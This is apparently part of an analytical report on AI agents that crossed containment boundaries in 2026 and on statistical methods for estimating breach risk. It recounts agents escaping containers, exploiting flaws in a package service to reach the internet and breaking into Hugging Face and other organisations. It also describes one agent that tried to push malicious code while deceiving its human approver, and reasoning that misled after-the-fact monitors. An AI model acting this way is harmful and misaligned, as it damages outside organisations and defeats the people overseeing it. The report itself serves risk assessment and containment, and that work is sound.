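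Most attackers don't need an escape. Google's investigators find that exploited flaws are the most common way into an organisation, ahead of stolen passwords and phishing, but attackers only need a flaw in something that faces the internet. Once inside, they can often reach the data they want over ordinary network connections. The intruders of December 2025 had an administrator's account before they attacked the hypervisor.

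Unlike most human attackers, an AI agent in a virtual machine starts inside the boundary. If it tried to get out, a forgotten network connection might work as well as an escape, but in a carefully configured system the hypervisor could be its main obstacle. Few real attacks have involved an escape, but most of the attackers had easier options, so the small number is poor evidence that escaping is difficult.

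## AI agents that crossed their boundaries in 2026

Between July and October 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached systems that should have been off limits. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the agent's task is to break into something and the usual safeguards are often off. The cases are therefore good evidence about agents with a reason to get into other systems, but not about ordinary coding or office agents.

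A test agent usually had to cross two boundaries before it could do harm, one that its operator had put around it and one that protected the outside system. The table lists the operator's boundary, except in the Medicare case.

| Date (2026) | Setting | Boundary crossed | Broad cause | Time to detection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic model, test built by Irregular | Internet block | Misconfiguration | About 7 months | Intrusion into outside systems |
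| From April | Anthropic models, three cases, tests built by Irregular | Internet block | Misconfiguration | Up to 3 months | Intrusions at three organisations |
| May | Google model, three cases, test run by Irregular | Internet block | Probably misconfiguration | Known by July | Intrusions into protected systems |
| 26 May to 5 July | OpenAI training and tests | Internet block | Software flaws, excessive permission | Early signs within days, full response on 5 July | Control of an internal service, then an outage |
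| June | OpenAI agent | Access limits of an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Public after about 3 months | Access to non-public files |
| 8 to 19 July | OpenAI hacking tests | Internet block and container | Software flaws, exposed credentials | 11 days | Intrusions at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI pre-release model | Sandbox | Unclear | Unclear | Post on GitHub |
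| Disclosed 5 August | Meta model, test run by Irregular | Internet block | Misconfiguration | Unclear | Intrusion at one organisation |
| Disclosed in summer | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, test run by Irregular | Internet block | Misconfiguration | Unclear | Action against an outside system |
| Disclosed in summer | Moonshot's Kimi K3, test run by Frontier Security | Network limits | Misconfiguration (disputed) | Unclear | Access to outside information |

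### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

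OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents got online through previously unknown flaws in this service.

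OpenAI ran the service, Artifactory, but another company, JFrog, had developed it. Most of the Qubes bulletins also involved a weak component from an outside supplier. A count of flaws by sandbox engine would leave out the one in Artifactory.

An isolation layer also failed. OpenAI states in its technical report that on 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox containers. This was a container escape. OpenAI's network controls still blocked one of these agents from the internet until it found a way through the package service. OpenAI left the escape out of its shorter blog post, so an analyst who read only the post would classify the whole incident as a network breach.

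By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. At Hugging Face, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Some of what went wrong resulted from excessive permission and didn't require a software flaw. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service, which let agents in separate runs exchange messages through it. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work in isolation.

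The time to detection depends on when you start counting. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and a security alert led OpenAI to investigate 11 days later, on 19 July. But agents in earlier runs had already reached the internet by 26 May, 54 days before that alert, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to the hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. After the package service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

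OpenAI has a monitoring system that reads its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the comparison somewhat favors the system.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case that OpenAI had described a day earlier. OpenAI had paused work on a pre-release model after the model left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where developers share code.

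### One testing company and four AI developers

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in 6 of the 141,006 runs the company examined. All three incidents involved tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses the hacking ability of new models. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did.

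In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of all kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity.

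Other companies had also used Irregular's tests. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got onto the internet during a test and broken into another organisation's systems, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters, in a story carried by The News, that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that it involved no "sandbox escape". CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

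Google had three cases in May, again in a test run by Irregular. According to a news report quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, Google's model got into protected systems and stopped each time after determining that they belonged to a real company.

The companies describe the cause slightly differently. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Meta attributes it to Irregular alone. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that the company unintentionally made internet access available. It also says the company mistakenly gave a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that the same underlying issue is behind every disclosure since Anthropic's. Anthropic, however, says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The accounts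 may be compatible, because Irregular mainly discusses one of Anthropic's incidents, but they leave it unclear whether there was one faulty setting or several.

Anthropic also changed its view of how much the models were to blame. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. For a count of boundary failures, the cause is therefore the open connection, and the models' behaviour helps explain why it led to intrusions.

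### Kimi K3, Medicare and OpenAI's list

The security firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and publicly reported that the model got past a sandbox and obtained information from outside the test (The Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*). The sandbox was built with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

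Frontier Security and AISI disagree about who was responsible for the open network route. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that the network settings allowed some outgoing connections, including to GitHub. Frontier Security calls this a leak in the sandbox, whereas AISI holds users responsible for their own configuration. According to Forkast, Frontier Security understood these settings to be the default for its type of test, which AISI disputes. The isolation software worked as configured on either account. If Frontier Security is right, however, the fault would resemble an insecure factory setting, which can qualify for a CVE, rather than the ordinary operator's mistake that AISI's account implies.

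*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

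The breach became public in September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it. But *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) covers emails and text messages that suggest the Australian government was slow too. The three months in the table are an upper limit on the time to detection, because they also include the time OpenAI took to report the breach and the time the government took to respond.

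OpenAI has also begun publishing a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered an early batch on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting such problems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the list had grown to 19 cases a month later, most of them from May or June. The four newest involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

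The kinds of data involved suggest that several of these 19 cases were breaches, but the total could be anywhere up to 19. Some may not be breaches, because an agent can misbehave without crossing a boundary, for example by cheating on a task or giving a false account of its work. Some may also already be in the table.

### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, which is unusually helpful because it gives the number of runs, describes an experiment to compare two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises). AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine with open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

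In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused to approve the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs must have involved Mythos 5.

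| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% measures how often agents went beyond their task when no technical boundary stood between them and the people they targeted. It isn't a breach rate, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI, no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines therefore held in all 122 runs, but the runs don't show whether they would have withstood an attempt to break out.

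Even as a measure of behaviour, the figure is hard to apply to other settings. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't previously seen a need to.

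A rate like AISI's applies to only one combination of model, task and safeguards, and experiments at two companies suggest how much it could change under others. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as the public ChatGPT. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

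The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

### How much misconfiguration explains

Misconfiguration is by far the most common cause in a simple count of cases. The table contains 14 cases, counting each of OpenAI's two episodes with the package service as one. The broad cause is known or probable for 12, and in ten of those it was misconfiguration. None of these ten would appear in a count of CVEs for sandbox engines unless Frontier Security is right about the default settings.

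Misconfigurations may not be the majority if causes are counted instead of cases. Nine of the ten misconfiguration cases happened in tests by Irregular, and according to the company they may all have had one cause. Kimi K3 would then be the second misconfiguration. OpenAI's two episodes involved different flaws in the same service. The count would therefore be two misconfigurations and two flaws, or perhaps four and two if Anthropic's first three incidents had separate causes. Either way, the numbers are too small to support a percentage.

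The way companies searched may also have made them more likely to find misconfiguration than other causes. Anthropic looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Such a review is good at finding open connections but could miss an agent that took over its own host and went no further. Anthropic's later and much wider search makes a serious case of that sort less likely.

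The intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved software flaws, reached further than any other case for which the companies have given details. The severity of the cases therefore does not suggest that misconfiguration is the bigger problem either.

Isolation software is rarely among the causes. In OpenAI's case, the internet block failed because of a package service, and Irregular's tests had no working block. The two clearest exceptions were both part of the OpenAI incident, in which agents escaped from containers at OpenAI and, at Hugging Face, went from a container to control of the machine it ran on.

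But an agent with an open internet connection doesn't need to escape its sandbox, and neither do most human attackers. AISI's runs fit this explanation, since the internet was open and nobody saw an attempt to break out. At OpenAI, the direct route to the internet was closed, and agents found unknown flaws in one of the few services they could reach. The record therefore supports checking network settings first, because this takes little effort and can prevent the most common kind of case. It doesn't show that a correctly configured sandbox would have contained the agents, because most of them were never in one.

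The outside systems also had weaknesses. Anthropic mentions weak passwords and services that required no login. Google's model guessed passwords in one case and found exposed credentials in the other two. The agents at Hugging Face used both exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws. An operator can't fix other organisations' systems, so once an agent is on the internet, the damage it can do depends partly on how well those organisations have secured them.

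### Missing denominators and undisclosed cases

Anthropic's two searches produced very different rates. One found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The other found seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, but this figure is barely meaningful as a rate because the transcripts include training exercises and fragments of larger runs. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations.

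None of these is the rate an operator needs. For the misconfigured tests, a useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open. It would then help to count the runs in which the agent discovered the open connection, and then those in which it had difficulty with its assigned task, since several of the agents looked elsewhere when that happened. A rate for the isolation software would require the number of runs in which an agent tried to get out. OpenAI's blog post gives the number of tasks in ExploitGym, 898, but not the number of runs or of attempts to cross the boundary.

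Outsiders also don't know how many agents AI companies run internally, or how many of those work under an internet block. They therefore can't say whether the Medicare breach was one event in a thousand agent-days or one in a billion.

The list of breaches is also incomplete. Anthropic started looking for breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, so the cluster of disclosures in July and August partly reflects when companies searched. Google knew of its three cases in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Other companies may have found similar cases without disclosing them, or may never have looked.

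The companies also disagree about what they should report. The public learned from outside researchers that OpenAI's agents had also posted messages on a German wiki. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had considered this a kind of misaligned behaviour it had already documented, but treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. According to Fortune (2026), no US law requires companies to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or two days for the worst, but these reports don't necessarily become public.

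As with CVE counts, companies that publish more about their incidents will look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 cases of agent misbehaviour taken from public documents. Of these, 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. It is very unlikely that Anthropic had seven times as many incidents as OpenAI and that every other company had none. METR adds that many public accounts are hard to interpret because they give too little information.

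Better monitoring should reveal more cases, but it won't find all of them. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its first three incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the whole environment as simulated.

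## Turning counts into a probability of breach

An operator usually wants to know the chance that a boundary will fail during a given month or set of runs. The simplest way to estimate this from a count is to assume that events occur independently and at a steady rate. If λ is the average number of events per year and T is the length of the period in years, the expected number of events is λT.

Now divide the period into N short slices. Each slice has a chance of λT/N of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λT/N)^N. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

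P(at least one event in time T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

Qubes published an average of about nine bulletins a year from 2018 to 2025. For one month, λT is 9 × 1/12, or 0.75, so the chance of at least one bulletin is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%. For a year, the chance is 99.99%.

These are chances that Qubes will publish a flaw. If 99.99% were the chance of a breach, practically every Qubes user would be hacked every year. To estimate breaches, we also need q, the fraction of those flaws that somebody successfully uses against the machine in question. The breach rate is λ × q. If q were one in 1,000, the rate would be 0.009 a year and the chance of a breach about 0.9%; if q were one in ten, the chance would be 59%. Nobody has measured q for Qubes, and it would surely be higher for a machine that holds a hostile program than for an ordinary laptop. Breaches through misconfigurations or flaws that are never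 published would add to this rate.

The same formula works for the engines that developers use to run AI-written code. These engines average 0.3 to 0.7 escape-class flaws per product-year, so a typical engine has a 26% to 50% chance of at least one such flaw appearing in a given year. For runc, with about 1.2 a year, the chance is 70%.

Analysts can test whether events arrive independently by comparing the variance of the yearly counts with their average. The two are about equal if events are independent, and the variance is larger if events clump. For the Qubes bulletins, De Gregorio found a ratio of variance to average of 1.16 after allowing for the trend, or 0.88 without the incomplete year 2025. Both are close to 1, but 15 years of data are too few to rule out a fair amount of clumping. With the most clumping that De Gregorio's test allows, a year with nine expected bulletins would have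 a variance of about 21 instead of 9. A count of 16 or more would then occur about one year in eleven instead of one in forty, which would make the surge of 2026 a little less surprising.

For other software, independence can be a worse assumption. In a dissertation on the operating system OpenBSD, Ozment found that discoveries of flaws depended on one another, and so didn't fit the standard models to them. The three runc flaws of November 2025 weren't independent either, since they shared a cause and a publication date.

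### When the count is zero

gVisor had no escape-class CVE in the two years that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. Dividing zero by two gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be before two clean years would be a surprise.

If events occur at rate λ, the chance of none in time T is exp(−λT). We take the upper bound on the rate to be the λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting exp(−λT) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λT = 2.996, or roughly 3. The upper bound is then 3/T, which for two years without an event is 1.5 a year.

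A similar rule applies to separate trials. If each of n trials has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they hadn't yet seen, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

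Two clean years can't show by themselves that gVisor has fewer escape-class flaws than runc, because the upper bound they give for gVisor, 1.5 a year, is above runc's actual average of 1.2. Over a longer period of about eight years, gVisor has had one known escape-class flaw. With one event instead of none, the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.74, and 4.74/8 gives an upper bound of about 0.6 a year, well below runc's average.

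People also misread the rule as a forecast. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) object to using it to set three as a reasonable limit on the number of future events. If gVisor's true rate were 1.5 flaws a year, the expected number over the next two years would be three, with a 35% chance of four or more.

The rule also applies only to trials in which the event could have happened. AISI's 122 runs without an escape give an upper bound of 3/122, or about 2.5%, on how often such runs end in an escape. They don't bound the chance that an escape attempt would succeed, because no agent tried to break out.

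### Adding what is already known

The rule of three ignores everything except the clean record. An analyst who knows how similar products have done can include that knowledge in a prior, a description of which rates seem plausible before looking at the new data. For a rate, the usual choice is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b. It works like an imaginary record of a events in b years. After x real events in T real years, the combined record is a + x events in b + T years, and the average rate is

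(a + x) / (b + T)

Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, the chance of at least one event in the next year is 1 − (B/(B + 1))^A, where A = a + x and B = b + T.

The table applies three priors to gVisor's two clean years. The second prior is a loose guess based on the other four engines in the comparison, which had three to seven escape-class flaws in eight product-years. It counts as only one year of evidence because the engines differ so much. The third prior treats gVisor as if it had runc's whole history of 13 escapes in 11 years.

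| Prior | a | b | Average rate per year | 95% upper bound | Chance of an escape-class flaw next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside knowledge | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Roughly like the other engines | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 13% |
| Just like runc | 13 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% |

The first row reproduces the rule of three. The second gives a considerably lower estimate and seems the most reasonable of the three, since gVisor's design, unlike runc's, keeps most system calls away from the host's kernel. Although every row uses the same data, the answer varies from 13% to 62%.

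*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows the same sensitivity to the choice of prior in a medical example. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new radiology contrast agent. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. With a prior built around the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, the bound fell to 0.11%. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral gave very different answers, so none of them could serve as a default.

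Choosing the highest plausible figure as a precaution can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best estimate gave 5.3%. Similarly, if an operator assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a breach alarm that has never gone off by accident, the first real alert will look less credible than it is.

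When a plan needs a single best guess, the upper bound is too pessimistic. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose estimating the probability of failure as 2/(5n) after n trials without a failure. For 1,000 such trials this gives 0.04%, compared with an upper bound of 0.3% from the rule of three.

### How long a flaw stays usable

All the rates so far measure how often people find flaws. For an attacker who already knows a flaw, the important quantity is the share of time the boundary is breakable, and the two can differ greatly. XSA-523, for example, was one advisory in 2026, but the flaw had been usable for 11 years. The KVM flaw that Hyunwoo Kim found was 16 years old, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026).

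Let μ (mu) be the number of flaws a boundary acquires per year and L the average number of years each one lasts. At any moment the boundary then contains μL flaws on average. If flaws arrive independently, the share of time with at least one present is

1 − exp(−μL)

*2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub's review of security in open-source software, gives typical durations for each stage of a flaw's life. A flaw goes undetected for 218 weeks. A fix then appears after 4.4 weeks, and an alert about the update follows ten weeks later. Projects that apply the fix do so within another week. The total is about 233 weeks, or 4.5 years.

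Take an engine that acquires one escape-class flaw every two years, so that μ is 0.5, and suppose GitHub's durations hold for it. How often the engine is breakable depends on what the attacker knows:

| What the attacker knows | Share of time the engine is breakable |
|---|---|
| Only published flaws, against an operator who patches within two weeks | 2% |
| Every flaw in the engine | 89% |
| One secret flaw | 100%, until somebody fixes it |

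The 89% is a rough estimate because GitHub's method probably makes flaws look older than they are, and its figures cover ordinary open-source packages, which may get less scrutiny than hypervisors. Halving the flaw lifetime still gives 67%. Fast patching is worth doing, but it shortens only the last 15 of the 233 weeks.

L should run until the operator installs the patch. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption software, distinguishes how long a flaw stays in the source code from how long attackers can exploit it. Attackers can exploit it from the release of the first affected version until the user updates. Users often keep running old versions, so the study treats its lifetimes as lower bounds.

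Some flaws are still open when a study ends, like the runc flaw that had been in Ubuntu's package for more than 625 days. A simple average would have to leave out such flaws or treat their time so far as their full lifetime. Survival analysis can include them because it estimates the chance that a flaw remains unresolved after any given time. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies this method to software projects.

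### Secret flaws and rediscovery

The best-known figures for flaws that somebody has found and kept secret come from RAND, an American research institute. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* says the research aimed to find out how long such flaws stay secret and how often someone else finds them independently. Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a mailing-list post of the study's main findings, gives an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

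A constant yearly risk of exposure fits these figures fairly well. Under that assumption, 20% of flaws would be exposed within 18 months and 25% would last more than nine and a half years. A secret method of escaping a virtual machine would have an 87% chance of still working a year after its discovery, and a 65% chance after three years.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes an exploit seller named Brown, who put the average life of an exploit lower, at about one year, and the maximum at three. If the average is one year and the risk is constant as before, a secret escape has a 37% chance of still working after a year. Brown spoke from experience and offered no dataset, but sellers do see which of their products stop working.

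RAND found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a given stock of secret flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied a larger set of more than 2,600 flaws and found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7% overall. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, and for both products more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The studies drew on different kinds of flaws, so both could be right. The 12.7% rate is close to the collision rate among working attacks on virtual machines at Pwn2Own, 4 in 31, though chance could easily have doubled or halved the contest figure.

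All of these rates are low enough that if an attacker knows a secret way out, the defenders will probably not discover it this year, even if they find and fix several others.

Low overlap also suggests that many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same hypervisor separately and find ten flaws each, one of which is on both lists. The second team found a tenth of the first team's flaws. If it also found a tenth of all the flaws in the software, there are about 100. In general, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the teams' totals and m is the overlap. It tends to be too low, because both teams find the easy flaws first. It is also very imprecise when the overlap is one, because a second shared flaw would have halved it.

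### Many attempts by copies of one model

If each attempt to cross a boundary has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one breach is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A small chance per attempt therefore isn't reassuring if a program can keep trying.

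Copies of one AI model, however, aren't independent the way rolls of a die are, because they have the same training and so mostly the same knowledge. If the first 500 copies don't know a way out of a particular hypervisor, the next 500 probably don't either, but if one copy does, many of the others might too.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that there is a 10% chance that a model knows something useful about the boundary. If it does, each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still one in 1,000, but the chance of any breach can't exceed 10%, however many copies of the model try.

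In most real cases p is uncertain and could lie between 0 and 1. Winkler and colleagues point out that if the uncertainty about p follows a beta distribution, the equivalent of the gamma for a chance per trial, the number of events in future trials follows a beta-binomial distribution. One simple beta distribution, with an average p of one in 1,000, gives a chance of n/(999 + n) that at least one of n attempts succeeds.

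| Attempts | Independent, p = 0.1% | One uncertain p for all copies | 10% chance that the model knows something useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 10% |

So the simple formula overstates the chance that anything gets out. The average number of successes is the same in all three columns, though, and for 1,000 attempts it is one. In the last column, there are no successes nine times out of ten and about ten successes the other time. An operator who sees one copy get through should therefore expect that others can too, and stopping that one copy won't be enough.

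Dependence between attempts can also work in the attacker's favour. If agents can use what earlier ones left behind, as some did in AISI's runs, p rises with successive attempts. Each new model also brings another chance that the attacker has useful knowledge. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance of having it, the chance that at least one did would be 65%.

These formulas also show that supporting a claim of safety takes many more test attempts than the real attempts it covers. Suppose an operator expects 1,000 real attempts on a boundary and wants the chance of any success to stay below 5%. Then p must be below 0.005%, and by the rule of three, establishing that with 95% confidence takes 60,000 test attempts with no successes. If we instead treat every value of p as equally likely before testing, and average over the uncertainty that remains afterward, about 19,000 are enough.

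### Two layers that share a weakness

Operators often put one boundary inside another, such as a container inside a virtual machine. If each layer fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both. That cause occurs 1% of the time (a fifth of 5%). Each layer also fails by itself another 4% of the time, and those separate failures coincide 0.04 × 0.04 of the time, or 0.16%. The total is about 1.2%, almost five times the figure for independent layers. With β (beta) for the shared fraction and p for each layer's chance of failure, the formula is

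P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

This is the β-factor model, which engineers in the nuclear, railway and chemical industries use for common-cause failures. The first term usually dominates, and it doesn't shrink when the operator adds another layer with the same weakness:

| Shared fraction β | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
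| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

If a fifth of failures are shared between layers, adding a third layer reduces the risk only from 1.16% to 1.01%. Keeping two layers and halving the shared fraction would reduce it to 0.70%.

Nobody has published a value of β for security boundaries. Processor flaws made up 22% of the Qubes bulletins in De Gregorio's study, so a fifth isn't an unreasonable guess, though most of those flaws don't allow an escape. In industrial safety, engineers following the international standard IEC 61508 estimate β by scoring a system against a checklist of design and operating practices. An operator with no failure data could use the same method.

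A common-cause failure needs a cause and something that exposes several layers to it. The layers may share hardware or a design, but they can also share the way people install and maintain them. For example, one team may configure two boundaries based on the same misunderstanding of the network. The incidents in Irregular's tests are a larger-scale example, if Irregular is right that they had one underlying cause.

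The 0.25% figure also holds only if both layers have to fail at the same moment. An intruder who gets through the first layer in March and stays unnoticed can wait until the second becomes vulnerable in June. The second layer then has to fail only at some point before somebody discovers the intrusion, and the chance of that is much higher than 5% if the intrusion lasts for months.

Quigley and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which multiplying upper bounds compounds their pessimism. If two layers have each withstood 60 attempts, the rule of three puts each one's failure rate at no more than 5%, and multiplying gives 0.25%. If nothing else is known and the layers are independent, the 95% upper bound on their joint failure rate is only about 0.11%, so the multiplied figure is too high by a factor of about two. Ignoring a shared fraction of 20% is the more serious error in practice,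 because it makes the multiplied figure too low by a factor of almost five.

### A checklist of common errors

Most bad estimates of this kind go wrong before anyone reaches a formula. These are the errors to look for:

- The count comes from the wrong rung of the ladder. If an estimate of breaches starts from published flaws and its author hasn't given a value for q, they have probably assumed that it is 1.

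- The denominator is missing or doesn't fit. Anthropic's rates per run and per transcript, for example, can't serve as p in 1 − (1 − p)^n, because neither is a chance per attempt.

- The cases selected themselves. Putting Pwn2Own's 82% success rate into the same formula gives three attackers a 99% chance of escaping from a virtual machine. That may be about right for teams with a working attack ready, but not for teams that have just started looking.

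- The rate has changed. The 53% chance of a Qubes bulletin next month becomes 89% at the pace of August to November 2026. A forecaster who can't tell which pace will hold should report both figures.

- The answer is more precise than the evidence. If a plan that relies on gVisor would be acceptable with a 13% chance of an escape-class flaw next year and unacceptable with a 62% chance, it needs better evidence about the boundary, and another decimal place won't supply it.

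## Adjusting human-era rates for capable AI systems

Most of the historical record comes from people who attacked software or searched it for flaws. An operator who wants to contain a capable AI system has to decide whether to adjust the breach rates in that record. One way to adjust them is to apply a multiplier. If a skilled person inside a boundary would breach it once in 50 years on average, and an AI system in the same position would do so once in ten, the multiplier is 5.

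This multiplier applies only to a system that is trying to get out, and doesn't account for how often a system tries. An operator who multiplies a rate for determined human attackers by a figure for AI skill gets the risk from a determined AI, which is higher than the risk from an agent that mostly does its work.

### Skill

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier simulated network, which was small and weakly defended.

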